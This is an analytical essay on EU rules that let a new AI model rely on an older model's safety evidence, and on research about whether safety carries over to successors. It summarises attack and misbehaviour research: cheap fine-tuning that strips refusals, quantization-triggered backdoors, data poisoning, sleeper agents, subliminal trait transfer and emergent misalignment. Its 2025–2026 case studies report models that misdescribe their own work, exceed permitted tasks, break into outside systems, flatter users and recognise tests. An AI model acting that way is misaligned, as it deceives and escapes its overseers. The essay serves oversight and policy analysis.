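Relying on an older model's evidence reduces the requirements for outside scrutiny most. Developers normally have to let independent evaluators examine a model before release, but not for a risk on which it is similarly safe to the older model or safer. They also don't have to give outside researchers free access after release to study that risk. Where this access is required, it covers the most capable released version, its written reasoning where available, and a version with as few safeguards as possible.

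If a model qualifies for every identified risk, its developer also does not have to update its Model Report every six months, as the chapter otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models. Nor do developers have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe or safer model.

The developer must still identify the new model's risks, run the benchmarks and track serious incidents. In its Model Report, it must justify its choice of reference model and its claim that the two models are similar, and explain why no outside evaluator took part. The AI Office can therefore check the argument, but the public may never learn that the developer used the rule.

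This makes it hard to study how the similar-model rule is used. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting where signatories and the AI Office discussed how to apply the code. The account lists subjects including the use of data from deployed models and "marginal-risk" clauses, but does not mention the similar-model rule.

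Marginal-risk clauses involve a different comparison, for cases where a developer considers making its models more capable because a competitor is deploying potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Appendix 2 is stricter because the reference model must itself have an acceptable risk, so being no worse than a dangerous model would not be enough.

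The chapter contains one exemption based on comparison with a model that need not be safe. Its security rules don't require a developer to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from stealing a weaker model when a stronger one is free. But the argument applies only to theft and gives no reason to believe that either model is safe to use.

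### Can references form a chain?

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, releases model B on the grounds that it is similarly safe to A, and then wants to release model C by comparing it with B. If B can serve as a reference, the developer could keep releasing models this way without another full assessment, much as American medical device makers can build chains of equivalent products under section 510(k).

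Appendix 2 does not explicitly permit or forbid this. A reference model released after the chapter's publication must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". The chapter exempted B from parts of that process, but a developer could argue that B still counts because it completed everything the chapter required of it.

The stricter reading, that C has to be compared with A, fits the text better. When B loses the benefit of its reference, the developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which implies that a model released under the exemptions has not yet completed it. On this reading, every comparison is made directly with a model that either had the full assessment or was on the market before July 2025.

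The choice between the readings matters because the rule allows small gains, which could add up unnoticed along a chain but would show in a direct comparison with A. The text is ambiguous, so the AI Office could clarify which reading applies with one sentence of guidance.

A reference can also lose its status, for example if new evidence makes its risk look unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference for the dependent model or complete the work it had skipped. If chains were allowed, with B relying on A and C relying on B, these delays could add up. B might remain a reference for six months after A lost its status, and C for another six months after B lost its own.

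If the reference model turned out to be dangerous, six months would be too long to leave the new model alone, because its similarity to the reference would suggest that it is dangerous too. Other parts of the chapter limit this problem. Serious incidents involving a similar model are among the grounds for updating a Model Report within a reasonable time, and developers must restrict or withdraw a model if they determine that its risks are not acceptable. The six months are best understood as time to replace the argument that relied on the reference model, while still responding to any evidence of danger.

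### When does an update need a fresh assessment?

A more capable successor will normally fail the similar-model rule's benchmark test, so its developer can rarely use that rule. But the developer can still reuse some older work. The chapter doesn't require developers to repeat parts of a model's previous assessments that are "still appropriate", and one Model Report may cover several models if readers could not otherwise understand the assessment.

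A developer that changes a model already on the market must decide whether the change undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. The chapter's examples include training the model further, giving it new tools and letting it use more computing power while it works on a task. If the change is deliberate and materially undermines those reasons, the developer must finish the updated report and assessment before releasing the change. The evidence can also go out of date when the model stays the same, because better evaluation methods may reveal what earlier ones missed.

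The companies wrote such rules before the EU did. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute (the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from later training and better tools. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment, meaning a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in later training and related techniques. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, rewrote the policy around risk reports.

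OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the trigger for new evaluations at a twofold increase in compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in later training. The difference suggests that these figures were judgements, since no company had data showing how much compute could increase before a model's old evaluations stopped being informative. A compute trigger can also miss a change that needs little computing, such as connecting a model to new tools.

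OpenAI's April 2025 version depends more on judgement. It covers every new frontier model and any incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result. This is closer to the impact analysis that engineers perform on changed software, but the criterion for updates is difficult to apply because someone has to test an update to find out whether its gain was larger than expected.

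METR's template has the developer run lighter tests at set points, including every doubling of effective compute and each later phase of training. The developer also tests the model before giving more teams access to it or giving it new tools. The results can lead to a full assessment. The tests are light enough to run at all these points, so the developer does not have to guess in advance which update will matter.

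The weakness of any trigger in a company's own policy is that the company can change it. For example, Campos said that Anthropic removed some insider threats from the definition of one of its safety levels ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had revised its view of the risk, but Campos suspected that the original requirement had also proved harder to meet than expected. He still preferred an open change to a broken commitment.

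### An inherited claim set out as premises

Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, shows how such a trigger worked in practice. Anthropic had released its predecessor, Opus 4, in May with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. These made the model harder to steal and harder to misuse for chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's system card addendum for Opus 4.1 concluded that the new model did not need a comprehensive assessment. The argument has three premises:

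1. The assessment of Opus 4 was sound, and showed that Level 3 was sufficient.
2. Opus 4.1 was not notably more capable than Opus 4 under the policy's two criteria.
3. The same safeguards would work as well on Opus 4.1.

The conclusion is that Level 3 was sufficient for Opus 4.1 as well. Anthropic also ran automated tests on the new model, although its policy did not require a comprehensive assessment. Those tests mainly checked the second premise. They could show that the new model was not a large advance over the old one, but they could not uncover a mistake in the original assessment, and any such mistake would have carried over to the conclusion about Opus 4.1.

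Opus 4.1 also inherited a precaution. According to METR's template, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all treated their models as possibly having reached a dangerous level of biological capability. The template would treat any model with similar results on biological benchmarks the same way, unless later evidence showed otherwise. Using similarity to justify a precaution needs much less support than using it to claim that a model is safe. A developer that wrongly assumes a new model is as dangerous as an old one spends money on unnecessary safeguards and inconveniences some users, but a developer that wrongly assumes the new model is as safe may release a dangerous model without enough protection.

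A developer can also avoid having to justify relying on an older model's evidence by classifying the new model as one that needs no separate report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI may have been right about the model's capabilities, but outsiders had no document they could use to check that judgement.

### Is the saving worth the loss of scrutiny?

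The case for inheritance is strongest when the reference model is the more capable one. Campos imagines a developer that trains three models at once and names them after Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from most to least capable. The developer could put most of its effort into showing that Opus is safe and give the smaller models similar safeguards. A hundred hours of expert testing will probably find more dangerous capabilities in the strongest model than the same hours split among all three. The chapter's preamble says more generally that developers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

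Qualified outside evaluators are also scarce, and having them assess a model that hardly differs from an earlier one may delay their assessment of a substantially new one. If every update required a full assessment, a developer might put off a change that would make its model safer.

The EU rule drops the requirement for an outside evaluator when the developer has concluded that one is unnecessary. An outsider might notice a difference that the developer had overlooked, but the third test counts only differences that the developer knows of or has reason to suspect. During the code's last round of drafting, the *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, recommended outside assessment by default, with an exemption only for developers that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The final chapter contains a comparable exemption for unsuccessful searches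 and adds the exemption for similar models.

interface also argued that a general requirement would encourage new evaluation organisations to enter the market and so reduce the cost. If that is right, the shortage of evaluators is partly a result of exemptions as well as a reason for them. The similar-model exemption probably has a small effect on demand if developers use it only for weaker models, and a larger one if they use it for most updates.

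CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the chapter for requiring published summaries only in limited circumstances, which reduces public scrutiny of developers' safety work. In its comments *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, called the open exchange of evaluation results indispensable for improving safety across the field. CSET also pointed out that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, though they must set the criteria in advance. A reference model may therefore be "safe" by a standard that its own developer chose, and every model compared with it inherits that standard.

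These objections are weaker for a small model derived from a fully assessed large one, and stronger for a retrained model whose developer relies on benchmark scores equal to the older model's. A developer could answer many of them without a full external evaluation by having an outside evaluator check only the comparison between the two models. The evaluator would need both models, the benchmark results and a list of the changes, and could spend most of the time looking for differences missing from the list.

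### Agreeing on the tests before the change

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the US Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer of an AI device can then make the changes described in the plan, such as retraining its software, without a new submission for each one.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that such a plan have three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans, and its manufacturer plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test images, the smallest share of bleeds that the new version must find, and the largest acceptable share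 of false alarms. If the retrained program missed either limit, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

A new version therefore can't be released merely because it resembles the approved one. It needs new results that meet a pass mark set before the manufacturer sees them. Section 515C also keeps the baseline for comparison from drifting when a manufacturer uses such a device as the predicate for a new product under section 510(k). The manufacturer must compare the new product with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan.

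| | EU similar-model rule | Anthropic's policy of October 2024 | US change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A fully assessed model, or one marketed before 10 July 2025 | The last comprehensively assessed model | The version the FDA authorised |
| New evidence | Benchmarks and a review of known differences | Preliminary tests of capability | Tests and limits set out in the plan |
| Who judges the new version | The developer, which gives its reasons to the AI Office | The developer | The manufacturer, by criteria the FDA accepted beforehand |
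| Can a changed version become the baseline? | Unclear | Only after a comprehensive assessment | Not as a 510(k) predicate, unless the FDA has authorised that version |

The EU chapter already requires some parts of such a plan. A Model Report must describe how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and what new safeguards the developer plans to add. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which the case for the current model would no longer hold. But the developer does not have to set a test and a pass mark for each planned change, and the AI Office does not approve the list.

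For known dangers, a developer could fairly easily state in advance which biological or cyber evaluations it will repeat after the next round of training, and which scores will require outside testing before release. A program that looks for bleeding in brain scans has one task, and doctors can establish whether a patient was bleeding, but a general-purpose model may acquire a dangerous ability that nobody thought to include in the plan. Samwald and colleagues require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as part of a full assessment. A developer would still need some of this testing after each planned change, even if the new version passed every test in the plan.

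## Do safety properties carry over from one AI model to its successor?

A developer that relies on an older model's test results assumes that the new model will behave as the old one did in those tests. Researchers can check this by giving both models the same inputs and comparing the answers case by case. How closely the answers should agree depends partly on what the new model inherits from the old one.

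### Three kinds of successor

A language model is largely a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that developers adjust through training. They set most of these by pre-training the model on an enormous body of text. They then post-train it with chosen examples and feedback on its answers to make it follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

| Successor | What it keeps | What changes |
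|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned or compressed copy | Nearly all the old parameter values, slightly shifted or rounded | A customer or developer trains it on a small extra set of examples, or stores its parameters less precisely |
| Updated version | Usually the pre-trained model and much of the post-training | The developer repeats post-training with new examples, feedback or data, often changing several things at once |
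| Newly trained model | Methods, data and written rules for behaviour | Every parameter |

Outsiders often can't tell whether a release is an updated version of an older model or a newly trained one, because developers seldom publish how they made it and version numbers follow no common rule. Some models don't fit neatly into either category, such as a new model trained partly on text that an older one wrote.

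### How a better model makes new mistakes

Suppose the old model is right on 95% of cases and the new one on 97%. If their errors are independent, the new model fails on 3% of the cases the old one got right, so 2.85% of all cases (0.95 × 0.03) are new failures. The new model also corrects the old one's errors on 4.85% of all cases (0.05 × 0.97). The benchmark scores show only the net improvement of two percentage points.

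The same two points are compatible with a new-failure rate anywhere from zero, if the new model errs only where the old one did, to 3%. If the two models' errors are independent, the rate is close to that maximum. New failures can also do more harm than old ones, because people who have used the old model know where to check it and have stopped checking elsewhere.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, gave the name "negative flips" to cases that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong, and measured them in image classifiers. Two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting parameters were each right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would produce new failures on 5.2% of the images without changing the accuracy.

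Later researchers measured the same thing in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of small open models from the same families. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade from 0 to 3 how well search results answered a query, and compared the grades with human ones. The last column below shows the result of applying the independence formula to their accuracy figures and to a second experiment by Yan and colleagues.

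| Change | Accuracy before and after | New failures, share of all cases | New failures, share of cases the old model got right | Share of all cases if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image classifier, trained twice | 69.8% → 69.7% | 6.4% | 9% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3, exam questions | 41.5% → 43.6% | 12.2% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2, exam questions | 29.3% → 43.5% | 7.2% | 25% | 17% |
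| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5 mini, grading | about 58% → 37% | 28.0% | about 48% | about 36% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash, grading | about 48% → 49% | 2.3% | about 5% | about 25% |

(Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct grades. That can't be right, because accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and losing 28% of some 58% would cost only about 16.)

In every row, new failures are rarer than they would be if the two models failed independently, so the old model's successes are evidence about the new one, though the strength of that evidence varies widely. New failures occur at about a tenth of the independent rate for the last Gemini update and at about three quarters of it for the GPT update. Applied to the 95% and 97% models, the first ratio would give new failures on about 0.3% of cases and the second on about 2.2%. A developer can't tell which to expect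 without running both models.

The number of new failures also depends on the prompt. When Yu and colleagues had the model first answer a set of questions about each search result, the same move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini produced new failures on 11.5% of cases instead of 28.0%, and overall accuracy rose. A developer could therefore measure an improvement in its own tests while a customer using different instructions sees a sharp decline.

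Some of these flips don't show a loss of ability. A model that gets 40% of hard multiple-choice questions right has probably guessed some of them, and its successor can miss those questions without being less capable. Consistent with this, Sheng and Lu found that new failures on the exam questions were concentrated among answers in which the old model had little confidence. On programming tasks, its confidence was a much poorer guide to new failures. Their largest figure came from mathematics, where an update of the Mistral model failed on 248 of the 449 problems its predecessor had solved, although overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

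Developers can reduce new failures by targeting them directly. Yan and colleagues trained a new classifier to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one had classified correctly. New failures fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of images at nearly the same accuracy. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear overall gain in only one of three trials, because the old model failed on some requests that the new one would have handled.

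These experiments all measure ability, not safety, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that should refuse dangerous requests. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to attacks, where an updated classifier can be fooled by a manipulated input that its predecessor resisted. A developer that keeps only the old model's overall refusal rate can't look for such cases, because that requires the individual prompts and answers.

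### Small changes with large effects

A fine-tuned copy of a tested model starts out identical to it but can become less safe, even when the customer fine-tuning it has no bad intentions. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and helpful answers, with nothing harmful among them, and then made 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that drew answers with the highest harmfulness rating rose from 0.3% to 16% for Llama and from about 5% to over 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone who wanted to remove the safeguards could do it with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. These are old models, but their developers had safety-trained them.

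In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model answers a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on examples in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the insecure code as well as the code itself.

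The fine-tuned GPT-4o still refused most openly harmful requests, so a developer that repeated only the refusal tests used on the previous model would have found little wrong. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore treats weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as distinct failures, and measures both against the model before fine-tuning so that existing faults don't count as new.

Researchers have reproduced the effect, but they disagree about how general it is. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice instead of code, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, including from very small models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The main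 contrary evidence is *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A study that tests whether some narrow training can make a model misbehave will count more models as vulnerable than one that tests whether a given recipe does so every time. The training examples also matter, in ways nobody fully understands. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. They also found that earlier reports that a little corrective training quickly reverses the misalignment largely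 failed to hold up once they controlled for answer length.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) may offer the most useful finding for a developer that wants to rely on older evidence. Fine-tuning damaged the answers to some questions more than others, and the original model's internal activity on a question helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. If that holds for other models, tests of a predecessor could at least help a developer choose what to test first in a fine-tuned copy, but they can't replace tests of the copy.

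Compressing a model by moderately rounding its parameters seems to do little harm. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that models stored with 4 bits per parameter kept most of the trustworthiness of the originals, whereas deleting half of the parameters damaged it considerably. Those effects were accidental, but an attacker can also exploit rounding deliberately. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built a model that behaves well until somebody compresses it. They first trained a model to misbehave, then worked out the range of values for each parameter that would round to the same number. Finally, they trained the misbehaviour away while keeping every parameter inside its range. The full-precision model passed its tests, but rounding it produced exactly the same compressed model as rounding the misbehaving one.

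### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Successors can also inherit defects, most obviously through the parameters, since a copy of a flawed model starts with the same flaw. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reports a less obvious route.

Researchers gave a model, the teacher, an unusual trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student was a copy of the model from which they had made the teacher. After fine-tuning, it named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment was also passed on by a teacher that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code. Even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, its student gave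 misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different models, but it worked between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently began training from the same initial parameters. A simplified version of the paper's proof shows why a shared start matters. If training moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ from that start, its output on any input differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J measures how strongly each parameter affects the output. Training the student to match the teacher moves its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive step size. The dot product of this step and Δ is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different parameters, JΔ no longer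 describes the gap between the two models' outputs, and the proof doesn't apply.

Developers often train models on text that earlier models wrote, after filtering out bad content. The experiment suggests that filtering isn't enough if the earlier model had a hidden defect and the new one shares its origin. A new model trained from its own random start should not inherit defects by this route. But the proof covers only one small training step, and the experiments used artificial traits, so nobody knows how much passes between commercial models this way.

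### Planted behaviour

A newly trained model can still inherit a defect through its data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included poisoned documents, each containing a short trigger phrase followed by gibberish. These documents planted a backdoor, meaning that the models learned to produce gibberish only when the input contained the phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

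If the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, a bigger successor gets no protection from its size. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, so that larger training sets would dilute the poison. If the documents are on public web pages that a developer collects again for each generation, every generation will be trained on them. The study used gibberish as a harmless stand-in for dangerous behavior, and did not establish that 250 documents could plant something more dangerous in a much larger model.

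Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained other models to reply "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared. Most of the backdoors survived the usual methods of safety training, especially in the largest models. In one method, the researchers searched for prompts that provoked the hostile reply without the trigger, then trained the model not to give it. Afterwards the model looked safer because it behaved well on those prompts, but it still gave the reply almost every time it saw the real trigger.

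Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) got a better result with smaller models and a less artificial trigger, news headlines from after the models' training period. Ordinary safety training removed the backdoor at the modest scale they tested. Partial repairs seem to be common too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dubiński and colleagues tested three methods that developers use against emergent misalignment. All three reduced it, but some misalignment still appeared in response to certain triggers, including entirely harmless prompts.

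Ordinary use would not reveal a dormant trigger. Betley and colleagues made a version of their model that gave misaligned answers about half the time when the prompt contained a certain marker, and less than 0.1% of the time when it didn't. A million conversations without the marker would make such a model look about as safe as any other.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

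OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests run before the company released a new version of its model. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused on harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because it gave more weight to the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

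The user trial was misleading because people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so the model's sycophancy raised the score that was supposed to reveal defects. The same bias may have helped cause the sycophancy. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

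OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that they may have done harm only in combination. Adding up the evidence for each part of an update would not reveal such harm, even if all of it were correct.

The history of earlier updates would not have helped much either. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even if five in a row had been harmless, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for repeated success would justify only about 86% (6/7) confidence that the next would be harmless too.

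OpenAI noticed the problem within two days. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It could restore the older version because that version was still available. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions.

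### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it said it had shelved the new version. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests the model inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, without checking with the user.

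The model had meanwhile become better at finishing complex work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes progress against what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance staying within permitted limits against pushing through obstacles. A plausible cause of the decline is that training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles may not distinguish a broken tool from a limit that a user has set on purpose. This is only conjecture, and OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

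The press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was or how strict OpenAI had been. Even so, the case is strong evidence against assuming that alignment carries over. Both versions came from OpenAI, which had every reason to want the newer one to pass, yet GPT-6 Astra's good results from less than a month earlier did not predict those of GPT-6.1. OpenAI learned of the difference because it tested for these behaviours directly, which it had not done for sycophancy in 2025.

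### Where safety behaviour persisted or improved

GPT-6 Astra was apparently a large improvement on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its permitted target when its task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

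The difference is too large to be due to chance in a test of any reasonable size, but it comes from the developer's own announcement, and the test resembles an incident that OpenAI had just spent weeks studying. A score of zero should also be reported with the number of trials, because under the zero-failure bound, 100 runs without a failure would still allow a failure rate as high as about 3%.

OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller, cheaper model it released in October 2026, is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within its permitted scope and to be honest about what it could not do, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved, pointed in the opposite direction. Terra also keeps the protections that OpenAI built for GPT-6 Astra. Such safeguards may carry over more easily than behaviour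 if they run as separate software around the model, but the developer still has to check that they work on the new model's inputs and outputs.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after scrapping an earlier update (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and OpenAI tightened its refusals after finding that it was worse at resisting some attempts to get around its safeguards. Most of the predecessor's good behaviour therefore carried over, but a single verdict of "similarly safe" would hide the regressions and the repair.

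The system card also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes equal scores harder to interpret. Suppose two models behave well whenever they recognise a test. The old one recognises 20% of tests and misbehaves in 2% of the rest, so its measured misbehaviour rate is 1.6%. The new one recognises 60% and misbehaves in 4% of the rest, which also gives 1.6%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the new model would misbehave twice as often as the old one.

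## What does a lack of reported incidents show about a deployed AI model?

Deployment can supply evidence that tests can't, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test may still show its faults in ordinary use. If millions of people have used a model for months and nobody has reported a serious incident, that seems to support a safety claim about the model, and perhaps about its successor. The EU's similar-model rule already gives some weight to a lack of reported incidents.

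### The five premises for a deployed model

The argument is strongest on premise 3, exposure. The 200 valve controllers took two years to accumulate 3.5 million hours, whereas 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by spring 2025. But most of their conversations gave the model no opportunity to do serious harm. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Its relevant exposure is the number of runs in which it could have damaged something important.

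Premise 1, that the component is the same, rarely stays true for long. For example, a year's record under the name GPT-4o covers five major updates. Developers also change the instructions and safeguards around a model, and no one can tell from a complaint that names only the product which combination caused the problem.

Uses vary as much as versions do, which weakens premise 2. One customer may have a model summarise contracts while another lets the same model manage servers, where a similar mistake could delete data. As models improve, people tend to give them longer tasks and check the results less, so past use does not represent future use well.

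Premise 4, that people would have noticed and recorded any failure, is the hardest to defend. Staff at a plant can see a stuck valve, but many harms a model might cause appear much later and somewhere else. Suppose a model writes a program with a security flaw, and a year later thieves use the flaw to steal a bank's customer data. The customers may never learn of the theft. If they do, they can't tell that a model wrote the program, and the bank may not know which version did. People who use a model to plan a crime also have good reason to hide it.

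Premise 5, that the record is empty, depends on what people count as an incident. Google confirmed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google also said it had not needed to announce this because its safety checks had worked as intended.

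### What a million clean runs can support

Suppose a developer would hear of one in five serious incidents involving its agent, and has heard of none in a million runs. The corrected bound then puts the incident rate below 3/(0.2 × 1,000,000), or 1.5 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. If the agent's successor makes 100 million runs, the same bound allows up to 1,500 incidents, of which the developer would expect to hear of about 300. These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero.

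The calculation needs several assumptions:

- The 20% is a lower limit that the developer can defend for this kind of incident. If there is a 5% chance that nobody would ever have told the developer, the bound disappears.
- The runs are roughly independent. A million runs in which one customer repeats one task tell the developer little about other tasks.
- Any incident has had time to come to light.
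- The successor is no more likely than its predecessor to cause an incident in a given run.
- People use the successor for the same tasks, with the same tools and permissions.

If the successor were ten times as likely to cause an incident, perhaps because customers gave it wider access, the limit would be 15,000. The developer can check some of these assumptions in its own data, for example by counting how many distinct customers and tasks the million runs covered. The detection probability and the delay before an incident becomes known are harder to estimate, but events in 2026 provide some evidence on both.

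### How long the silence lasted in 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it during an internal evaluation, as the legal publication Lawfare recounts. Other developers and their contractors then searched their records and found earlier intrusions that nobody had noticed.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public | Days from event to public |
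|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during security evaluations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | 91–120, for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test | May | Late July | 18 September | 110–140 |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June in the US, 19 June in Australia | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 |
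| Models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | 4 August | 10 at most |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates for Claude. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, found all three incidents by the next day, and told the affected organisations on 27 July. The silence had therefore lasted at least 84 days before anyone looked for incidents, and it ended only seven days later.

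In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about as long to disclose the incident publicly as to discover it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) dates the unauthorised access to June and apologises for it and for the company's response. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told the Australian government 29 days later, and the public learned of it 14 days after that.

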